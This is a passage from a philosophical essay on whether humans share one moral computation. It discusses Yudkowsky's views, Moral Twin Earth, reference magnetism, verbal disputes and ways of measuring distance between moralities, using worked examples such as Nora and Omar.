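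But an agent can give a reason weight and still keep its verdict. Nora scored reporting her colleague at 6.2 and dealing with the matter privately at 4.8. A new argument worth one point to the private option would raise it to 5.8, and she would still report him. To find out whether she counted the argument, an observer would need to measure how close she came to changing her mind.

Factors other than reasons also change verdicts. Rehren (2020) compared people's moral judgments over time and found that the changes were hard to explain as responses to reasons. An observer therefore needs a baseline for how often verdicts change when the reasons stay the same, as with framing effects.

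In 2020, Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer reported a controlled experiment on 1,332 students in philosophy classes. Some students read an article on the ethics of eating meat and discussed it for 50 minutes, while a control group did the same for charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the meat-ethics group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the control group. Campus restaurant receipts for 495 students showed that the share of purchases containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat-ethics group and stayed at 52% in the control group.

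I think this is the best evidence here that moral arguments can change people's verdicts and behaviour. The arguments may not have been the only cause, because students could also watch a video and may have been influenced by their classmates. In a later experiment, the same researchers found a similar change in opinion whether or not students saw footage of factory farms, so the video probably wasn't the main cause. Teaching may change how people judge as well as which reasons they know. In *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023) attribute the changes they found to students relying less on intuition.

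Asking people to think about their reasons can affect their verdicts, so an observer should collect verdicts before asking for explanations. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes research by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski in which people who thought about reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral norms.

The observer could test whether kinship counts for Bob by giving him many pairs of cases that differ only in whether the liar is related to him. If Bob is consistently more lenient towards relatives, the observer can show him the pattern and see whether he defends it or corrects it. Stubborn Bob, who says that kinship makes no difference but goes on excusing his brother, does neither. Whether kinship counts for him depends on whether we go by his verdicts or by what he accepts.

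## Whether people who differ still mean the same thing by "right"

Suppose Bob and Sally run different moral computations by every criterion. If "right" names whatever computation the speaker runs, they mean different things by the word and don't actually disagree when they argue about what is right. Many philosophers think any theory with this result must be false. Yudkowsky accepts the result, but only for minds very unlike human ones.

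### Water on two planets

In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that "water" names whatever stuff actually fills the lakes and taps around the people who use the word. That stuff turned out to be H₂O. They took "water" to be a *rigid designator*, a term that picks out the same thing in every situation we can use it to describe. The phrase "the liquid in the lakes" isn't rigid. If alcohol had filled the lakes, the liquid in the lakes would have been alcohol, but water would still have been H₂O.

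Putnam imagined a Twin Earth, exactly like Earth except that a different chemical, XYZ, falls as rain and quenches thirst. People there call it "water". If a visitor from Earth points at a glass of XYZ and says "That isn't water", and a local says it is, both are right. Chappell's *Moral Twin Earth* (2011) points out that nobody feels the two really disagree.

Yudkowsky treats "right" as rigid, which is why he thinks killing would still be wrong after a pill made everyone want to kill. But rigidity only fixes what one speaker's word refers to across imagined situations, and doesn't ensure that two speakers refer to the same thing. In Putnam's Twin Earth example, "water" is rigid on both planets but refers to a different liquid on each.

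### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s, Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons used a moral version of this story against Richard Boyd. Boyd thinks "right" refers to the property that causally regulates people's use of the word. Roughly, this means that some causal process tends, over time, to make people apply the word to acts that have the property. He allows for serious mistakes along the way. The argument against him goes like this:

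1. "Right" refers to the property that causally regulates its use.
2. On Earth, let that property be maximizing happiness.
3. On Moral Twin Earth, the property of fulfilling certain duties regulates the word instead. Otherwise people there use "right" much as Earthlings do. They use it to reason about each other's well-being, they usually do what they call right, and they treat it as more important than almost anything else.
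4. So "right" refers to different properties on the two planets.
5. Suppose Abe would make people happier by breaking a promise. An Earthling says this would be right and a Twin Earthling says it wouldn't. Both can be speaking the truth.
6. But the two clearly disagree, so Boyd's theory is wrong.

Steps 2 and 3 only have to be possible, because Boyd's theory is supposed to explain what words would refer to in any community. Steps 4 and 5 follow from the first three. A defender of Boyd therefore has to dispute step 6, either by denying that the speakers disagree or by denying that people who disagree must contradict each other.

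In *From Moral Realism to Moral Relativism in One Easy Step*, Horgan and Timmons (1996) argue that realists who model "right" on scientific terms such as "water" end up as relativists. Their argument also works against Yudkowsky if we replace the property that causally regulates the use of "right" with the computation the speaker runs.

Richard Hare told a similar story in 1952, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. His speakers apply "good" to quite different people and actions, but all of them use it to commend. Hare thought they still disagreed, and concluded that moral disagreement is a conflict between commands rather than beliefs.

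### A heap of 91 pebbles

Yudkowsky's *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008) describes a species that cares only about making correct heaps of pebbles. Its members can't say what makes a heap correct. A great leader declared a heap of 91 pebbles correct, and his followers built many more of the same size, but later generations scattered them. Two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957 pebbles, and the war ended when a philosopher placed a heap of 103 beside a heap of 19. A heap is correct when its number of pebbles is prime. Since 91 is 7 × 13 and 1957 is 19 × 103, neither size is correct.

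The two countries were asking the same question, so they really disagreed. Yudkowsky thinks humans share no such question with pebble-sorters or with a paperclip maximizer. He uses "p-right" for what the pebble-sorters pursue. A human and a pebble-sorter can agree that splitting a heap of 38 into two heaps of 19 is p-right but not right in the human sense, and neither has a reason to change what it does.

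Yudkowsky denies that this makes him a relativist. He holds that humans are better than pebble-sorters, while pebble-sorters are only p-better than humans. In his view, "better" concerns such things as whether people live and are happy, and it doesn't mean "more human" any more than "prime" means "popular with pebble-sorters". One reader replied that relativists could accept all of this and would just say "the morality that humans in fact have" where Yudkowsky says "morality". The reply seems correct, at least about pebble-sorters.

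Yudkowsky's *Hot Air Doesn't Disagree* (2008) holds that when something acts differently from a person, the difference rarely suggests that it has moral arguments that could change the person's mind. In a later discussion, a reader asked what "disagree" adds once we know what each side wants. Another reader answered that it indicates whether the two sides could expect to reach a common answer by arguing. By that standard, we can't yet say whether Earthlings and Twin Earthlings disagree, because the story leaves out how they would respond to each other's arguments. Merli's *Return to Moral Twin Earth* (2002) similarly argues that the example is underdescribed and loses its force when someone fills in the details.

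In *Moral Kombat*, Elliott and Isserow (2024) imagine another planet where people call an act "right" only if it involves strenuous exercise, and say that "obligatory" acts help with losing fat. Hardly anyone would think those people were discussing morality.

| Who uses the word | Guides action as "right" does | Similar verdicts to ours | Do they disagree with us? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Twin Earthlings | Yes | Often | Yes, according to Horgan and Timmons |
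| Pebble-sorters | Yes | No | No, according to Yudkowsky |
| Exercise enthusiasts | No | No | Probably not |

Someone who thinks the Twin Earthlings disagree with us might be responding to the way their word guides action, to their familiar verdicts, or to both. The pebble-sorters' word also guides action, but their verdicts are unfamiliar, so they are a better test of whether guiding action is enough for a shared meaning.

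### How different speakers could share a meaning

Jackson and Pettit hold in *Moral Functionalism* that "right" names the property that plays the rightness role in *folk morality*, meaning what people already accept about morality. To find that property, we could list everything people accept about rightness: that right acts are usually fair, that breaking a promise normally needs an excuse, that people who think an act is right usually have some inclination to do it, and so on. We then replace "right" with *x* throughout, and "right" names whatever property *x* comes closest to making the whole list true. The list can therefore contain mistakes, just as people confuse weight with mass in everyday physics.

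Jackson thinks the list that matters is the one people would reach after reflection and debate, which he calls *mature folk morality*. Bob and Sally can mean the same thing by "right" even if their present lists differ, as long as their lists would eventually match. Jackson accepted that groups whose lists stayed different would mean different things, and evidence that lists would converge is weak beyond fairly ordinary cases. His account also implies that the Twin Earthlings have different moral concepts from ours, which Horgan and Timmons call "objectionably human‐centered" (quoted in Elliott and Isserow).

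A second approach is *reference magnetism*, an idea from David Lewis. On this view, a word refers to the property that best combines fit with people's use of the word and naturalness, meaning how well the property marks a real division between things. People have often called pyrite "gold", but "gold" refers to the element because the element is a much more natural category than "the element or pyrite". This also gives a reason to think that Sally means wrong and not quong, since a cutoff at ten billion people isn't a natural boundary.

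Billy Dunaway and Tristram McPherson (2016) apply reference magnetism to Moral Twin Earth. As a simplified illustration, suppose "right" refers to the property with the highest total when we add its naturalness to its fit with how speakers use the word. Maximizing happiness scores 0.8 for fit on Earth and 0.6 on Twin Earth, while fulfilling duties scores 0.6 and 0.8. If fulfilling duties scores 0.5 for naturalness and maximizing happiness only 0.1, fulfilling duties has the higher total on both planets, by 1.1 to 0.9 on Earth and 1.3 to 0.7 on Twin Earth. "Right" then refers to fulfilling duties on both planets, so the speakers contradict each other about Abe, and the Earthling is wrong.

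If the naturalness of duties is only 0.2, however, happiness scores higher on Earth (0.9 to 0.8), duties score higher on Twin Earth (1.0 to 0.7), and the two words refer to different things again. So the account works only if one moral property is considerably more natural than its rivals, and it isn't clear how anyone could check this without first settling the moral argument. The account does plausibly imply that the pebble-sorters are still talking about primes, since primeness fits their use perfectly and duties don't fit it at all.

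Finally, moral words might share a meaning because they do the same job. Ralph Wedgwood (2001), among others, explains the meaning of moral terms by their role in reasoning about what to do. If this role alone fixes what "right" refers to, Earthlings and Twin Earthlings use it to refer to the same property. But the pebble-sorters' word "correct" probably refers to that property too, since they think the only good reason to do anything, even eat, is to sort pebbles. They would then be wrong about almost everything they call correct. Yudkowsky would say they are mostly right about a different subject, which seems a better description of people who can recognize prime numbers.

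The practical role also doesn't determine by itself whether "right" refers to happiness, duties or something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a theory of reference looks contrived if it works only for moral words. Boyd's theory was meant to cover "water" and "gold" as well.

### Disagreeing without contradicting each other

All these approaches try to find a meaning that speakers on the two planets share. Elliott and Isserow think this is unnecessary, because disagreement depends on the speakers' attitudes and not on what their sentences mean. Suppose Bob says "I want the window open" and Sally says "I want it shut". Both are telling the truth, but they still disagree about what to do with the window. An Earthling and a Twin Earthling who had to decide together whether Abe should break his promise would be in a similar position.

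Others suggest that people on the two planets disagree about what "right" *should* refer to. This explains their disagreement only if both sides mean the same thing by "should", and Horgan and Timmons could repeat their thought experiment with that word.

The practical problem of what to do may remain even if everyone knows what each word means. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) describes a hypothetical visitor to Moral Twin Earth who knows both what is right and what is right in the local sense. She still has to decide which to act on.

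### Whose intuitions count

Janice Dowell rejects Horgan and Timmons's appeal to intuition. Competent English speakers know how to use "water", so their judgment that XYZ isn't water is evidence about what the English word means. But nobody on Earth speaks the language of Moral Twin Earth. Our feeling that "right" means the same there is a guess about a foreign language, and Dowell thinks such guesses show little about what our own moral words mean.

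This is a good objection to treating the intuition as decisive. A defender of Horgan and Timmons could reply that translators often have to work out what a foreign word means from how people use it, and the story describes that use in some detail. But translators can check their guesses by talking to people, which nobody can do here. Dowell's objection also doesn't affect the intuition that Bob and Sally disagree, since both speak English.

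Dogramaci (2021), in *Are We Playing a Moral Lottery?*, doesn't find the intuition of disagreement very strong. He is sure that he disagrees with his colleagues, but not that ancient Egyptians disagreed with Aztecs about whether human sacrifice was "permissible". He also sees an advantage in denying that remote communities disagree. If a hundred communities all contradict each other, at most one can be right, and each should worry that it isn't the lucky one. That worry disappears if they are talking about different things.

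Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues (2011) tested how ordinary people think about moral disagreement. Students read about acts such as a man killing his child because he finds the child unattractive. For two people with opposite views of the act, they rated how strongly they agreed that at least one must be wrong. They agreed most when both people came from the students' own culture, less when one belonged to a remote tribe with very different values, and least when one was an alien who cared mainly about increasing the number of pentagons in the universe.

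The pentagon-loving alien is much like a pebble-sorter, so these answers fit Yudkowsky's view that such creatures mean something else by "right". But the students may have thought that both judges meant the same thing, and that whether it is true depends on who is judging. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The drop for the remote tribe counts against the unity claim as a description of what people believe, though people who believe that humans have different moralities could be mistaken.

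Justin Khoo and Joshua Knobe (2018) found cases where people say that two speakers disagree but deny that at least one of them must be wrong. This is a problem for step 6 of the argument against Boyd, because Horgan and Timmons treat the appearance of disagreement as evidence that the speakers share a meaning and contradict each other. If people see disagreement without contradiction, the appearance of disagreement is much weaker evidence of a shared meaning.

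### "Goodness" and "human values"

A single speaker may also use different moral words for different things. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness*, John Wentworth (2025) argues that people's use of "goodness" doesn't match what they actually value. He thinks people can find their values by imagining things and noticing which feel "yummy" or fill them with longing. His own examples include a great night of dancing and a mathematical theory of minds. He learned about goodness instead from parents, teachers and books, through lessons such as sharing with other children and not stealing. On his account, "goodness" covers whatever people tell each other they should value.

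If he is right, Bob and Sally could have very different values and still mean the same thing by "good", because they grew up with the same messages. Their use of the same word would then not be evidence that they run the same computation.

Several commenters objected that Wentworth was describing desires. One of them values helping sick friends but finds driving their groceries across town annoying. Another pointed out that people absorb many social norms so thoroughly that following them feels good, as when a 12-year-old longs to wear what older girls wear. Wentworth accepted that such norms become part of a person's values once they produce the feeling by themselves. A third asked about a sadist who loves torturing animals but has learned that it is wrong. Wentworth replied that the sadist might still have practical reasons to stop, such as keeping his friends, and that if nearly all humans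 enjoyed torturing animals, then according to their own values they should do it.

That reply shows how far Wentworth's "values" are from what most people mean by "right". His account of "goodness" has a different problem. A reformer in a slave-owning society can say that slavery isn't good even though everyone around her teaches that it is. If "good" meant whatever people teach, she would be contradicting herself. Wentworth has a better case for saying that "values" and "goodness" differ than for his definition of either.

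### Same meaning, different computation

Two people can mean the same thing by a word without following the same procedure for applying it. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but "elm" still meant elm when he used it, because he relied on other speakers who could. A botanist identifies elms by a method Putnam didn't have. Similarly, if reference magnetism or a shared practical role fixes what "right" refers to, Bob and Sally can mean the same thing by it no matter how differently they judge.

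People can also follow the same procedure and mean different things. Putnam's twins both identify what they call "water" by its look and taste, but one refers to H₂O and the other to XYZ. Two egoists, Bob and Sally, might both run the program "find what benefits whoever is running this program". If each calls the result "right", the word refers to Bob's benefit when Bob says it and to Sally's when Sally says it. Carol, who swaps the words "forbidden" and "permitted", could run the same moral computation as Bob but mean by each word what Bob means by the other.

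So neither kind of sameness implies the other unless we assume, as Yudkowsky does, that "right" names the speaker's own moral computation and that both speakers attach the word to the same part of it. Without both assumptions, a critic can't show that Bob and Sally are talking past each other by showing that they compute differently, and a defender of the unity claim can't show that they compute alike by pointing out that they seem to be arguing about the same thing.

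## Whether the choice of criterion decides the answer

Bob and Sally may mean the same thing by "right" and still compute differently, so only a criterion of sameness can tell us whether they run the same moral computation. A critic can argue that this makes the unity claim a matter of choice:

1. Agreement after idealization, shared structure and shared reasons are all reasonable ways to understand "the same computation".
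2. They give different answers about whether humans run the same moral computation.
3. No further fact shows which of them is correct.
4. So whoever chooses the criterion decides whether the unity claim is true.

We can call this the *stipulation argument*, since to stipulate is to decide what a word will mean. Step 1 is easy to accept, because even for computer programs, which people can read line by line, different purposes lead to different notions of "the same algorithm".

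### Five pairs

We can check step 2 by applying each criterion to five pairs of agents, along with the simplest criterion, which is whether the two agents' present verdicts agree.

| | Same verdicts now | Same verdicts after idealization | Same structure | Same reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara and David, who reach the same verdicts by different procedures | Yes | Depends which arguments they hear | No | Yes |
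| Bob and Sally, if they differ only about whether executions prevent murders | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth and her copy, after hearing two arguments in opposite orders | No | Depends how the idealization handles order | Yes | Yes |
| Nora and Omar, who weight harm and loyalty differently | No | No, unless their weights change | Yes | Yes |
| Sally and a paperclip maximizer | No | No | Only if any setting will do | No |

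No two columns are the same, so step 2 holds for these pairs. Present verdicts cannot support the unity claim, because people disagree about abortion. The other criteria can make the claim trivially true or almost certainly false, depending on how someone specifies them.

| Criterion | Unity is trivially true if | Unity is almost certainly false if |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdicts after idealization | The idealization turns everyone into the same judge | Idealized judges must agree about everything, including what to do with a galaxy |
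| Same structure | A setting can contain a person's whole morality | Everyone's settings must be nearly equal |
| Same reasons | An observer can invent the reasons after seeing the verdicts | The reasons include details such as "harms Bob's brother" |

Carlsmith describes a slide towards stricter criteria in debates about AI risk, where people come to distrust the values of more and more humans as well as those of AIs.

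Step 4 is still misleading. A town planner can decide whether "tall" means over 50 metres or over 100. Her choice can affect whether the town has any tall buildings, but it doesn't change how high the buildings are. Similarly, choosing a criterion determines what "all humans share one morality" means. Unless the criterion makes that claim trivial, whether it is true then depends on what humans are like.

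### Dropping the disputed word

David Chalmers's *Verbal Disputes* offers a way to find out whether people disagree about the facts or only about what a word means. He uses an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves around the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means being north of it, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. People who know how the man and the squirrel moved have no further facts to discover about whether he went round it.

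Chalmers's test is to ban the disputed word and look for a disagreement that remains. The remaining disagreement has to be part of the original dispute, which roughly means that settling it either way would settle the original. For example, two people who disagree about whether a man is a murderer can stop using that word and still disagree about whether he stabbed someone. If no such disagreement remains, their dispute was probably verbal. The result depends on who is arguing, since one pair may differ only over a word while another pair, using the same sentence, differs over the facts.

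Suppose Ines says that all humans share one morality, and Jack says they don't. Ines explains that nearly everyone counts harm and betrayal against an act. Jack explains that some people would still disagree about abortion however long they reflected. Chalmers suggests giving each meaning its own label. Let "share₁" mean having the same reasons, and "share₂" mean reaching the same verdicts after idealization. If Ines and Jack then agree that humans share₁ a morality but don't share₂ one, their dispute was verbal.

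Other people who argue about the unity claim may have more to disagree about. Without the phrase "share one morality", they could still dispute any of these claims:

- Most moral disagreements would end if people had the same factual beliefs.
- Hearing more arguments brings people's verdicts closer together.
- Few people's final verdicts depend on the order in which they hear the arguments.
- Nearly everyone counts the same considerations for and against an act.
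- People give those considerations similar weights.
- One procedure, with a few settings for each person, predicts people's verdicts on new cases.
- There are moralities that no human child could learn.

Most of these claims can be true or false independently of the others. For instance, people might all count the same considerations but weight them very differently.

Once we know which reasons, weights and verdicts people share, it's hard to see what else we would learn about them by finding out which of these "one morality" refers to. Ines might insist that we still have to ask whether having the same reasons is what sharing a morality *really* is. Chalmers thinks questions like this matter only to people interested in the word.

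His test has an exception that could matter for morality. If a language had only one moral word, banning it would leave people unable to state a moral disagreement, even a real one. Chalmers thinks "ought" may express a *bedrock* concept, one so basic that people can't explain a disagreement about it in simpler terms. A Kantian and a consequentialist might agree about every non-moral feature of an act and still disagree about whether someone ought to do it. Ines and Jack might likewise agree about everything on the list but disagree about whether Bob ought to change his mind about abortion. Their disagreement would then be about morality, not about whether humans share a computation. On Yudkowsky's account, "ought" should not be bedrock, because it names a computation that someone could in principle describe without moral words.

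### Why people argue about words

Cohnitz (2020) notes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that the right response to a merely verbal dispute seems to be to declare it over. But Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that disputes over how to use a word can be well worth having. They call such a dispute a *metalinguistic negotiation* when people use the word in competing ways, often without discussing the word itself. For example, two cooks taste a chili and agree about how hot it is, but one calls it spicy and the other says it isn't. The label matters because cooks tend to stop adding spice to a dish once everyone calls it spicy.

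More is at stake with "torture". The United Nations defined it as inflicting severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The US Justice Department once counted an act as torture only if it caused pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent damage to a significant bodily function. One person may call waterboarding torture under the UN definition and another may deny it under the Justice Department's, and both may be right. They still have reason to argue about the definition, because the one a government adopts can affect how it treats prisoners.

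The phrase "one morality" also has practical effects. People who think Bob and Sally share a morality will encourage them to keep arguing and look for a mistake, while people who think their moralities differ may advise them to stop and strike a bargain. So Ines and Jack could agree about every claim on the list and still have a useful argument about whether to use the phrase.

But the phrase can also mislead. If someone showed that people have the same reasons and then announced that humanity shares one morality, listeners might expect argument to end most moral disputes. Chalmers accepts that disputes over words such as "torture" can matter, but recommends making it clear when a claim is about a word. Plunkett and Sundell reply that people addressing a wide audience may have good reason not to make this clear, because listeners already have attitudes towards the word that a paraphrase would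 not evoke.

Critics doubt that metalinguistic negotiation is as common as Plunkett and Sundell think. *Spicy, tall, and metalinguistic negotiations* argues that their account makes competent speakers implausibly unaware of what they are communicating, and that people can negotiate this way only if they know they are using a word in different senses. Marques argues in *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do* that such negotiations are neither necessary nor sufficient for a genuine dispute about values. These are serious objections to treating Bob and Sally's argument about abortion as a negotiation over "wrong". They matter less for Ines and Jack, who have already said what they mean and can openly discuss which usage is better.

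Plunkett and Sundell also need to prove less than their critics suggest. They point out in *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* that even without conclusive proof of their analysis, we can see that genuine disagreement between two people isn't enough, without substantial further argument, to establish that they mean the same thing.

### Choosing a criterion for its purpose

A defender of the unity claim can challenge step 3 of the stipulation argument by asking what the criterion is for. Chalmers recommends a similar approach in philosophy generally. He would ask what role we want something to play and what can play it, instead of asking what the thing really is. One role for "the same computation" is prediction, as with the two calculators that have the same circuit.

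We can't use agreement after idealization to make this prediction, because it is what we want to predict. Shared reasons help a little, since two people with the same reasons are bound to agree when every reason favours the same option. Suppose each of *n* reasons is equally likely to favour either of two options, independently of the others. The chance that they all favour the same option is 2 × (½)ⁿ, which is 50% for two reasons and about 0.2% for ten. The two people may agree about many other choices, but an observer who knows only their reasons can't be sure which.

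A shared structure with known weights is much more useful, because an observer who knows the weights Nora and Omar give to harm and loyalty can predict which trade-offs they will disagree about.

Other purposes call for other criteria. If Bob and Sally want to know whether to keep arguing, they should ask whether arguments they can follow would lead them to agree, which is a modest version of convergence. If Sally is deciding whether to let Bob choose for both of them, she should ask how much she would lose by her own standard.

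This is a good answer to step 3, because a purpose can give us a reason to prefer one criterion. But it also divides the unity claim into several claims that need separate evidence. A defender who has shown that people share reasons can't assume that arguing will lead them to agree, or that it would be safe to give any one of them unlimited power.

### Choosing the best explanation

A defender could instead use whichever description best explains people's verdicts. The number of human moral computations would then be something to discover, like the number of blood groups.

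Suppose researchers prefer the shortest description that fits everyone's verdicts. As in the earlier example, one shared procedure takes 900 symbols, and each person's settings take 100. The researchers could instead divide people into two groups, each with its own 900-symbol procedure. Each person would then need 96 symbols, 95 for their settings and one to record their group.

| People in the study | One procedure | Two procedures |
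|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 + 100 × 100 = 10,900 | 1,800 + 100 × 96 = 11,400 |
| 1,000 | 900 + 1,000 × 100 = 100,900 | 1,800 + 1,000 × 96 = 97,800 |

The shorter description uses one procedure for the small study and two for the large one, even if both studies contain the same mix of people. A larger study does give better evidence of a real difference, but the second procedure shortens the description by only about 3%. People might reasonably say that the two groups have slightly different versions of one morality, and we can't tell from the length of the description whether they are right.

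The best explanation may also have little to do with what a defender wanted to show. If Prinz is right, for example, the best explanation might be a shared learning process. A slaveholder and an abolitionist would then run the same computation, though neither would have misapplied it. Any explanation of behaviour still depends on assuming that people mostly pursue what they value.

### Measuring a distance instead

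We could stop asking whether two moral computations are identical and measure how far apart they are. One possible measure is

d(A, B) = the probability that I(A) and I(B) give different verdicts on a case drawn at random from a stated collection,

where I is an idealization, which may leave the judges as they are. For Nora and Omar, the distance is the 18% worked out earlier.

This deals with the problem of chains. If A and C give different verdicts on a case, B must differ from at least one of them, so

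d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C).

If eleven people are in a line and each differs from the next by 1%, the two at the ends differ by at most 10%. The measure doesn't require a point along the line where one morality stops and another begins. It also shows how much a difference in the sixth decimal place matters.

The measured distance still depends on which cases researchers choose. People will look close together on a list of everyday favours and far apart on a list of disputes about abortion and euthanasia. But this choice is easy to see, and researchers can report the distance for several lists.

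Counting cases also gives a disagreement about pizza the same importance as one about torture. We could instead measure how much each person would lose by letting the other choose. When the options were those where h + l = 10, Nora lost 57% of her score by letting Omar choose. Omar would lose only 33% of his by letting Nora choose, since he scores 6 for his own choice and 4 for hers. This measure isn't a true distance, because a distance should be the same in both directions. But it may be more useful to someone deciding whether to trust another person with a decision, because Omar has less to fear from Nora than she has from him.

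A defender of the unity claim might use distances to argue that any two humans are closer to each other than either is to a paperclip maximizer. This is plausible for everyday cases but much less certain for plans for a galaxy. It is also a low standard, since two people could meet it and still disagree about most of the things they argue about. A better test would compare the distance between two people with how often people contradict their own earlier verdicts.

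### What to fix in advance

The stipulation argument works against the bare sentence "all humans share one morality", because its truth depends on choices that people rarely state. A defender can avoid the argument by making those choices before collecting any verdicts. For a claim about agreement, they include:

- which people the claim covers, and how many exceptions "nearly all" allows, so that nobody can later dismiss the dissenters as defective;
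- which cases the judges will consider, and in what words;
- what information and arguments they will receive, and in what order;
- which changes of verdict will count as corrections;
- how much disagreement would show that the claim is false.

A claim about shared structure also needs a limit on how much information the settings can contain, and a claim about shared reasons needs a list of the considerations that can count as reasons. In either case, the defender should check that a paperclip maximizer would fail the test, because a test it would pass is too easy.

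For example, a researcher could recruit 1,000 adults from twenty countries, give them the same summary of the facts, and present the same arguments in random order. The adults would then judge 200 cases, and judge them again a month later. The researcher might predict that, for 95% of pairs, the two people will disagree with each other at most five percentage points more often than they disagree with their own earlier verdicts. Comparing the two rates allows for random errors, which might otherwise look like differences in values. Nora and Omar share both a structure and a list of reasons, and they never contradict themselves, but they disagree about 18% of choices. If most pairs were like them, the prediction would be false.
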